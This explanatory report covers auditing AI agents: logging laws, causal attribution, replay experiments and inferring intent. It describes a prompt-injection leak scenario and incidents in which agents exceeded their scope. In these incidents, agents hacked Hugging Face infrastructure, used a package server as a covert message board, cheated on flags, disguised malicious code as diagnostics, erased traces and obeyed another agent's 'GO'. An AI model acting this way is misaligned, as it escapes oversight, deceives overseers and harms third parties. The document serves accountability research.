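### Rules that need judgment

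A program can check P-7 because the policy refers only to recipients, hashes and times. Suppose the firm also forbids disclosing identifying information about clients in external emails, and the agent writes to a supplier that "our client, who runs the only pharmacy on the island, plans to sell". The email doesn't name the client, and a stranger couldn't identify the client from it, but anyone on the island could.

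People may agree on the text, recipient, policy version and grant but still disagree about whether the email broke the rule. Another log wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what "identifying" means. Zhao treats such rules as ones this kind of audit can't check.

A firm can make the rule easier to check only by changing the claim. It could forbid emails that contain a name, address or account number from its client list. A program can check for these, but the pharmacy email would pass. Or the firm could name three reviewers and count an email as a violation if two of them, reading separately, think a local person could identify the client. The auditor can then establish how the reviewers voted, though a client may still think they were wrong.

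Often the auditor can report the disagreement and still reach a useful conclusion. Suppose reviewers read 500 emails and agree that 470 comply and 12 don't, but can't agree on the other 18. The violation rate among those 500 emails is between 2.4% and 6%, depending on how many of the disputed emails are violations. The 12 clear cases are enough to contradict a claim that the agent never discloses identifying information.

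Laws contain many terms that are open to interpretation. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires firms to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so two lawyers with the same storage records could disagree about whether a firm kept its logs long enough. Establishing whether an email complied with a company policy such as P-7 also doesn't settle whether it broke data protection law or any other law.

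### What laws require companies to record

Few laws were written with an AI agent's email in mind, and some laws preserve much more of the evidence needed to prove a violation than others.

| Law | What companies must record or report | Minimum retention, or deadline | Protection of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risks, major changes and monitoring of high-risk systems | Six months | None in these articles |
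| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business communications, approvals, grants of authority and compliance manuals | Three years for communications, six for the main account books | A full history of changes, or storage that nobody can erase |
| 21 CFR 11.10 | Actions that create, change or delete electronic records under the US drug regulator's rules | As long as the underlying record | An automatic audit trail that preserves earlier entries |
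| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large developers of such models | 72 hours to report | |

The company concerned keeps the records or files the report under all five. Outsiders mostly get to see them through a regulator.

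### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A regulator could use these logs to determine whether a named person checked a particular match. For other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer decides which events are relevant.

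The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both duties cover only the logs that each party controls. If a vendor hosts the system and holds the logs, the deployer may have no logs to keep.

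Six months is a short time to keep logs if nobody notices a problem at first. Anthropic's staff discovered in August 2026 that Claude had broken into an outside system in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the transcript.

One part of Article 26 generally requires police to get authorization from a court or similar authority within 48 hours when they use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. The police must also document each use in the case file. A regulator can compare the case file with the authorizations to check whether a documented search was authorized. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. This protects the people in the footage, but it also removes some of the evidence of what the search involved.

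Human oversight is harder to document than a search. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms often offer an organizational chart as evidence of oversight. The IAPP would expect the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, what would make them intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. With these records, a regulator could check whether the reviewer intervened when the firm's own rules required it.

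None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

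The rules will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If software sold in early 2027 rejects a job applicant in 2029, the rules may therefore not require anyone to log the decision. The firm's email agent probably isn't a high-risk system unless the firm uses it for one of the listed purposes.

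Providers will have to give regulators access to any existing logs on request, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the 2026 regulation also lets the office order a company to explain its system and keep any data the office considers necessary. The office can appoint outside auditors and fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the national authorities. These powers belong to public bodies, so the rejected applicant would have to complain to one of them or rely on data protection law.

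### The two logging standards

Standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 omits. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

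Both standards are still drafts. In September 2026, Zhao found the international standard at the final-draft stage and the European one awaiting approval. Catalogue entries give publication dates in May and June 2027, which would leave companies about half a year before the first deadline.

The ISO/IEC draft makes risk the main criterion for deciding which events to log. The logging component may be part of the AI system or a separate service, so a developer can add a second log writer outside the harness, but keeping all logging inside the harness also seems to satisfy the draft. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error details, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers among the information to log. An auditor could use these to establish when a system failed and who was using it, but would need a grant or similar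 record to establish whether that person had permission.

The European draft would require companies to keep logs for longer than six months if a foreseeable harm is irreversible. They would have to keep them until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which is a clear improvement for harms that take years to surface.

The word "integrity" could cause confusion because CEN uses it to mean both accuracy and completeness, whereas security engineers often use it to mean protection against alteration. A vendor might sincerely advertise the "integrity" of a signed log even though the signature can't show that the log is complete. A buyer should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

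### Two older models

Rule 17a-4, which covers US brokers and dealers, comes closer than the AI Act to preserving everything that a violation claim needs. Under the text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a broker must keep:

- copies of its business communications and "any approvals thereof", for three years
- powers of attorney and other evidence that somebody granted discretionary authority over an account, also for three years
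- each version of its compliance manual, until three years after it stops using that version

If the leaked email had come from a broker's agent, an SEC examiner could ask two years later for the message, any approval of it and the manual in force when it was sent. The examiner could then use these records to determine whether the email followed the broker's own rules.

The rule also protects records against later changes. Until a recent amendment, brokers had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, according to an SEC guide. They can now instead use a system that logs every change, with its time and author, and can recreate the original record.

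The rule requires brokers to keep approvals, but it doesn't define what counts as a good one. A broker could comply by archiving a chat confirmation that the agent's interface generated. The archiving system must automatically verify that its process for storing records is complete and accurate, but that check doesn't establish that every message reached the archive, as the JPMorgan messages did not.

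The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for electronic records guards against people altering data after entering it. Under eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, a computer-generated audit trail must "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete a record. An inspector can tell from the audit trail whether somebody changed a laboratory result after its first entry, but not whether the first entry was true.

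"Independently" here seems to mean independently of the person using the system, since the company still runs it. An audit trail that is independent in this sense would still be an improvement on many agent logs. If an agent enters laboratory results, an audit trail in the laboratory's database provides a record separate from the agent's own, while one in the agent's harness doesn't.

The rule also requires authority checks to ensure that only authorized people can alter a record. It requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, so a scientist who lets an agent sign results in their name could be held responsible for entries they never read.

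### Incident reporting in California and New York

Unlike logging rules, incident-reporting laws require companies to disclose serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the Californian law as the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Under *SB 53*, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, it must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

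Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework by looking at its website. It is much harder to establish whether the developer followed the framework, because the records of what it did are inside the company and the law sets no particular standards for what the framework must contain. An auditor has little to check if the developer promised only to "assess" a risk, and would have much more if it had promised to run three named tests before every release.

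The emergency office can check a report against the 15-day deadline only if it knows when the developer discovered the incident, which isn't always clear. Suppose the break-in at Hugging Face met the law's definition of a critical incident. If the incident was the compromise of OpenAI's own package server, which OpenAI found on 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July. If it was the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and had until 4 August. The office would need OpenAI's internal alerts and messages to choose between these dates.

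New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Reports will arrive sooner under its 72-hour deadline, but they will probably contain less information, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed more than 72 hours to discover that they were investigating the same attack.

Neither state's office can conclude that no incident happened just because it received no report. The developer may have missed the incident, judged it too minor to report, or concealed it. Whistleblower protections are an important part of the Californian law because an employee may be the only source that the developer doesn't control.

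### The case for modest logging duties

The stated aim of Article 12 is traceability. The CEN draft interprets this as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Neither check depends on who approved a particular email, so it may be unfair to criticize Article 12 for failing to settle claims like the one about P-7.

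Lawmakers also had reasons to keep the article general. It has to cover hiring software, medical devices and border control, and a list of mandatory records that suited one would be wrong for the others. Logging also adds complexity and can slow down the AI system, according to the ISO/IEC draft.

This is a good answer to the complaint that Article 12 can't settle every dispute, but it is less convincing for the two checks that the draft does promise. Logs that a system generates about itself can reveal that it left its intended purpose, but they are weak evidence that it never did. An authority that wants that assurance will need a second writer. The standard could require one for only the most consequential actions. Zhao similarly proposes that guidance ask for a named second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment.

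### The privacy case against fuller records

More complete logs also contain more personal information. A full transcript of an office agent may include health information, complaints about colleagues and drafts the employee decided not to send. The employer could use it to monitor staff, and a thief could steal it. For these reasons, the AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, and VDE reports that the draft international standard would allow third parties access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed.

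For many policies, auditing conflicts with privacy less than it seems to. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For P-7 these are the sender, recipient, attachment hash, time and grant, so an auditor could check every email in March without reading any of them. Hashing the recipient's address as well would add little privacy, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

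Rules that need judgment are harder to check, since nobody can tell from a hash whether an email identifies a client. A rule against identifying clients is meant to protect their privacy, but to enforce it the firm has to keep the sensitive text and let reviewers read it. The firm could limit the intrusion by having reviewers read a small random sample within a week, then deleting the text and keeping only their verdicts. But if a client later disputed a verdict, nobody could recheck it.

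## Claims about what caused an outcome

Suppose the transcript of the leaked email shows that one document contained a sentence telling the agent to mail the folder to a journalist, and that the agent sent the file two steps later. This establishes a sequence. If the firm compares thousands of runs and finds that runs with such a sentence leak more often, it also has a correlation. Saying that the sentence caused the leak means that without it, the agent would not have sent the email, or would have been less likely to. A log contains only what happened, so even a complete and authentic log rarely settles such a claim by itself.

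A correlation may reflect only how somebody assembled the data. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined 9,199 test runs in which an attack made an agent act unsafely. In 84.9% of them, the malicious text arrived in a response from a service, but 84.6% of the test cases delivered it that way, so that share alone doesn't show that agents trust services too readily. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for services as for local sources such as files. The interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that the route mattered.

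### What the links in a trace mean

A trace shows the order of spans and links them as parents and children, but a parent is only the operation that started the child. In the email run, the `invoke_agent` span is the parent of the tool call that read the document, the later `send_email` call, and every harmless tool call in the run. No parent-child link connects the first two calls, even if the sentence in the document caused the email.

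Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, try to add the missing links. Their software pairs each request with its result, then has a language model mark where a later step used content from an earlier one. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. Another agent compared rankings at step 16 but left out the film *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 gave an answer of five films instead of six. The chain 12 → 16 → 19 is easy to verify because adding the film gives the right count. Most runs have no count to check, so the link remains the language model's interpretation of the text.

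### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The planted sentence passes if, without it, the agent would have kept the file inside the firm. Many other things pass too, such as the employee's request for a summary and the firm's decision to give the agent email access. The investigator still has to choose which causes matter, and usually picks the ones that somebody should have prevented or could change.

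The but-for test fails when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Suppose two documents each contain a planted sentence that would be enough on its own to make the agent send the email. If the investigator removes either one, the agent still sends the email because of the other, so the test gives the wrong result that neither sentence caused the leak.

To handle such cases, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition under which the investigator may change other circumstances, within limits, before applying the test. Here the investigator first imagines the second document without its sentence. The email then depends on the first document's sentence, so that sentence counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the second document's sentence. The main limit is that the email must still go out in the changed circumstances as long as the suspected cause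 is present. Halpern later proposed a stricter version, under which the investigator may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the two sentences together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The order of events can also matter. Suppose the agent acts on the first document and finishes without opening the second. If the first document had been clean, the agent would have opened the second and sent the email anyway, so again neither document's sentence passes the but-for test. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the agent never opened the second document. The first sentence then counts as the cause, and the second does not. A complete transcript can show that the agent never opened the second document.

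Two errors can also cause a failure only in combination. Fixing either one would rescue the run, so each seems fully responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent repeats it:

```
keep both errors:     the run fails 100% of the time
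repeat one step:      the run fails  30% of the time
repeat both steps:    the run fails   9% of the time
```

Repeating either step alone lowers the failure rate by 70 points, but repeating both lowers it by only 91, less than the sum of 140. The Shapley value divides the 91 points between the steps by averaging each step's effect over both orders. A step lowers the rate by 70 points if the agent repeats it first and by 21 if it repeats it second, so each step's share is 45.5. On an artificial case with the same total, Shah's software estimated shares of 44 and 45 points.

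### How well readers find the decisive error

Most investigators read the log, or have a model read it, and name the step that went wrong. Researchers test how well this works on collections of failed runs, each labeled with its decisive error, which is usually the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used collection, Who&When, built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The best methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

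Results have improved a lot since then. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on replayed runs and deliberately inserted faults, and the model outperformed much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of 220 failures that includes everything the agents read as well as what they wrote. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs.

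| Collection and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and the ability to re-run | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, DeFA in October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA on a sample of text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

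Progress on Who&When depended on tracing how steps used each other's content, not just on better models. When Deng and colleagues gave three recent models a whole run and asked only for the decisive step, the models scored between 15% and 18%. The best result on the original collection still identifies the wrong step in nearly half of the runs.

The high scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how its creators made it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those in which the outcome changed to failure. The labels have the advantage of resting on an experiment, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes naturally. The simple method that scored at most 18% on Who&When scored about 70% on Who&When Pro.

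### Problems with the labels

People labeled the runs in the original collection by reading the logs, and some of their labels are questionable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw text of the collection's 58 hand-crafted runs. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. For most of these 26 runs, the labelers blamed a different agent. That agent may well have made a mistake, but correcting it probably would not have saved a run that was about to crash.

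The researchers also had Claude read 88 of the Who&When runs in full and mark where each fault began. It chose a step before the labelled one in 37 runs. The definitions explain part of the difference, since an early fault may remain easy to correct for a long time. Early faults can also be hard to connect with their symptoms. In one run from another source, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

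Different labelling rules can blame different steps for the same failure. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the second. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its model to favour the earlier step when a later one only passes a mistake on. Even under one rule, Chen and colleagues' annotators initially scored 0.64 for agreement on which step to blame, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

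A method may also score highly at naming the step that caused a failure without analyzing the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they studied. In most failures in their own collection, which came from simulated customer service, the agent gave up before finishing, and by convention the failure label goes on the point where it gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which replay confirmed that the agent could no longer reach the goal. On those, naming the last step did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have succeeded at any point, so there may be no single step that caused the failure.

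### Replaying a run with one thing changed

An investigator can test a causal claim more directly by restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue. This requires more saved material than most operators keep:

- the exact model version, which somebody must still be able to run
- the harness version and the settings, such as how much randomness the model uses
- the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and every message the model had received
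- the result of every tool call
- the files, databases and other state that the tools could read or change

Default telemetry contains little of what a replay needs. A proxy that copies all model traffic would capture most of the text, but not the files and databases. The investigator must also replace any tool that has lasting effects with a simulated one, or each replay of the leak will send the confidential file again.

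A saved state can look complete but lack information needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tool calls sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of the model. They restored five copies of each state, all with the same random seed. The copies agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position made every copy match the original. The final scores never differed, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. An investigator should therefore replay the unchanged run first and compare it with the original record.

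The result also depends on where the replay starts. Suppose the planted sentence led the agent to copy the confidential file into an outgoing folder, and the email followed five steps later. If the investigator restores the state just before the email and deletes only the sentence, the copied file is still in the folder. This replay measures the effect of the agent still seeing the sentence at that point. To measure the sentence's whole effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the agent read it.

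### Why one replay is not enough

An agent can reach different outcomes from the same starting point because of random word choice and rounding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. If an investigator had taken one of those nine runs, changed a line of the prompt and rerun the test once, the behaviour would probably have disappeared even if the line was irrelevant, because 79% of the original runs did not show the behaviour.

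The remedy is to compare rates over many runs. Suppose the firm restores its email agent to the moment before it opened the document, connects it to a dummy gateway, and runs it 200 times with each of three versions of the document. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Version of the document | Leaks in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the planted sentence | 46 | 23% |
| Without it | 6 | 3% |
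| With a harmless sentence of the same length | 7 | 3.5% |

Removing the sentence lowers the leak rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 26. The harmless sentence is a placebo, and the low leak rate with it suggests that the agent responded to the instruction and not merely to a longer document.

With only ten runs of each version, the firm might have seen two leaks with the sentence and none without it. That would be weak evidence, because even if the sentence made no difference, two leaks among 20 runs would both fall in the group with the sentence 24% of the time.

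About 6 of the 46 leaks in the experiment would probably have happened without the sentence, so the sentence accounts for roughly 40 of them, or 87%. If the replay reproduces the original conditions, the sentence very likely caused the original leak too. But no number of replays can rule out that the original leak would have happened anyway.

Shah uses the same approach to find the step where a run went wrong. The software keeps everything before a step, has the agent redo that step and continue, and repeats this many times. But redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. If a support agent wrongly issues a refund, this is usually the step where it decided to do so, rather than the tool call that carried out the decision. Shah has validated the method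 only on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is not yet known.

### OpenAI's analysis of the July 2026 incident

In its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These explanations rest on different kinds of evidence.

The evidence about impossible tasks is an association between a task being unsolved and agents discussing it. In the ExploitGym test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. It is also hard to explain as discussion causing tasks to go unsolved, since models had already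 failed at them across many attempts.

METR's transcripts make it more plausible that impossible tasks led agents to look for a way out. The agent that started the main board had worked for seven hours and concluded that its task was impossible before it asked others for help. But impossible tasks were not enough on their own. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 had an unsolved one, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. A direct test would give some agents only solvable tasks, keep everything else the same, and compare how many in each group look for a way out.

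OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Since the company set the budgets, this comparison is closer to an experiment, if agents with different budgets had similar tasks.

The evidence about safeguards is experimental. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models. Because OpenAI deliberately varied the set-up, this is good evidence that the set-up affects the behaviour. It suggests that the break-in would have been much less likely with the production set-up.

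The experiment doesn't show which part of the set-up helped, because the harness and the prompt changed together. Two more groups of runs, one with only the new harness and one with only the new prompt, would separate their effects. The report also calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce. It gives the size of the fall in the compromise rate, but not the rates themselves or the number of runs. If the original rate was 30%, OpenAI would have needed about 1,000 runs with no compromises to establish a hundredfold fall with 95% confidence.

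Neither finding shows that training caused the behaviour. The message-board figures compare tasks and the experiment compares set-ups, but neither varies the model's training. Even if the system prompt has a strong effect, training could still have created the tendency, because a prompt can suppress a tendency it did not cause.

For evidence about training's role, OpenAI relies mainly on reviews of the chain of thought from earlier training runs. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also increased in at least one of them. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, but the more serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI also found individual runs in which training rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to recreate a hidden software library, but found a way to copy the original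 instead and was rewarded for it.

These are good reasons to suspect training, since rewards are meant to make behaviour more common. But a rise during training is a correlation. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have cheated more because it could find more ways to cheat. A proper test would be to train a second copy from the same starting point without the faulty rewards, then give both copies the same tasks. Training is partly random, so one pair of models might not be enough, and each additional model would be expensive. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour "likely" made the idea of using the package server as a message board more evident to the agents.

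METR's investigators could not run even the less demanding experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from replaying the attack with the model that led it. The scope of their investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has urged independent root-cause investigations when AI agents misbehave.

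Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models more often realize they are being tested. If both changed, comparing old models with new ones can't separate their effects. Researchers could instead keep one model fixed and remove the clues that it is in a test. If it then misbehaved more, awareness of testing would explain at least part of the improvement.

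## Claims about intent

Three parties could have intended the confidential file to leave the firm: the employee who asked for the summary, the company that trained the model, and the agent that sent the email. Claims about each party's intent need different evidence.

| Claim | What it would mean for the leaked email | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The employee intended it | She asked for the summary as a way to get the file to a journalist | Her messages, her motive, and any steps she took to hide the request |
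| The developer intended it | The company wanted its model to send out confidential files | Training instructions, reward rules and internal discussions |
| The agent intended it | It sent the email because that would get the file to the journalist | What it does when somebody changes what the email would achieve |

A developer's purpose can differ widely from what its agents pursue. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company trained persistence and collaboration with other agents into the research model that led the July 2026 attack, so it did want those traits. But METR found that the agents' instructions restricted them to one specified vulnerability in the program they had to break into, and warned that any other approach would fail. Those instructions are evidence against the claim that OpenAI wanted the attack.

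OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. What the team knew bears on how careful the company was, but is little evidence of its aims.

### How courts infer a person's intent

Courts can't observe a purpose, so they infer it from what a person did, knew and stood to gain. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's act and the defendant realized this. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that jurors must weigh the inference for themselves, so a judge may not tell them that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do.

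Suppose the employee renamed the file "lunch menu", typed the press address herself and deleted the chat an hour later. Someone who meant to leak the file would be much more likely to do all this than someone who attached the wrong document. If she had only asked for a summary, her conduct would fit an innocent purpose at least as well as a guilty one.

The law also has to specify what the person must have intended. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on computer crime, and compares the attack to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread far faster than he expected. He argued that he never meant to cause damage, but in 1991 an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access.

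That precedent is of limited use to a prosecutor because Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff started a test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Prosecutors would need evidence that a person intended the access, and even the statute's provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. What the staff learned in May would be relevant but probably not enough.

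In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the losing side argued that its opponent must have known this was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew, because the software did only what he had written. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer often can't predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

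### A behavioural definition for AI systems

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent for AI systems in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness or feelings. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In the paper's example, a robot surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not become more attractive to it if that were guaranteed to kill the patient too. It intended the patient to survive, because it would have had no reason to operate if survival were certain without surgery.

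The same test can be applied to the leaked email with invented numbers. Suppose the agent values the journalist having the file at 10 and dislikes using up the firm's mail quota, at a cost of 1:

```
send the email:                                        10 - 1 =  9
don't send it:                                                   0
don't send it, but the journalist gets the file anyway:         10
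don't send it, but the quota is used up anyway:                 -1
```

If the journalist were certain to get the file anyway, not sending the email would be at least as good for the agent as sending it, so the agent intended the delivery. Using up the quota was only a side effect, because the agent would still prefer to send the email even if the quota were certain to be used up anyway.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes a related definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. Loosely, the intended outcomes are the smallest set of outcomes whose loss would change the agent's best plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later restated the idea in Halpern's mathematics of causation and added a reference set of actions to compare against. If an investigator compares the email only with uploading the file to the journalist's website, the comparison can't show whether the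 agent cared about delivery, because both actions deliver the file. The reference set also has to include finishing without sending the file.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* also counts useful steps towards a goal as intended. In early coverage of the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were "not explicitly hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By the paper's standard, if access to Hugging Face's servers was a means of passing the test, the agents intended to gain access, even if they meant no harm.

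Intent in this sense also depends on what the agent believes. If it mistook the press address for a colleague's, it intended to send the file to that address but not to leak it. A transcript helps here because it shows what the agent had read about the address before it acted.

### The case against such language

No log contains the 10 and the 1, and a language model may not have stable preferences like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally about research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which it argues attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

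In the best-known case, a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky produced strings of signs that looked like short sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videotapes of the sessions, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. He could not have learned this from notes that listed only Nim's signs. Similarly, a reader may interpret an agent's message about saving itself very differently if they can also see that the prompt invited it.

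A behavioural definition answers part of this criticism because it involves no claim about an inner life. The complaint about anecdotes is harder to answer because published accounts of AI misbehaviour, including those of the July attack, rely heavily on striking lines from a few transcripts.

For many purposes an overseer can avoid the word "intent". In the invented replay experiment, the agent leaks the file in 23% of runs with the planted sentence and 3% without it, which is enough for the firm to start fixing the problem. Intent becomes useful for predicting what the agent will do in new situations. An agent that only follows an instruction will stop when the instruction is gone, but one that is pursuing an outcome may look for another route when the firm blocks the first.

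### What actions can show

An agent's actions can often rule out a purpose. The agents in the July attack had to capture a "flag", data that proves they broke into their target. Most had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, yet according to OpenAI, many kept trying to exploit Hugging Face for days. If they had only wanted the flag, they could have submitted it and stopped.

An agent's description of its own actions can also be evidence of intent. METR reports that one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. A false label is fairly strong evidence that the agent was trying to avoid detection, but it doesn't show whether the agent had a person or an automated filter in mind. METR's reading of the transcripts suggests that agents often thought about automated checks and only rarely about human investigators.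 Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, also found that agents tried to remove traces of their work.

Failing to act is weaker evidence of intent, because the log will lack a report whether an agent decided to keep a secret or never thought of telling anyone. In its search of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none in which an agent did so. In the few cases where agents considered it, they wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to report anything.

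### What the reasoning text adds

The chain of thought can help an investigator choose between explanations that fit the same actions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of reasoning and found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. It found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the assignment. The reasoning text counts against Fortune's suggestion, made a month earlier, that the models may not have considered their work cheating, though that was a reasonable guess from outside.

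Reasoning text can also reveal a mistaken belief about permission. OpenAI described a case in which an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A log of its commands would show the pause and the attack that followed, but not the agent's reasons for either.

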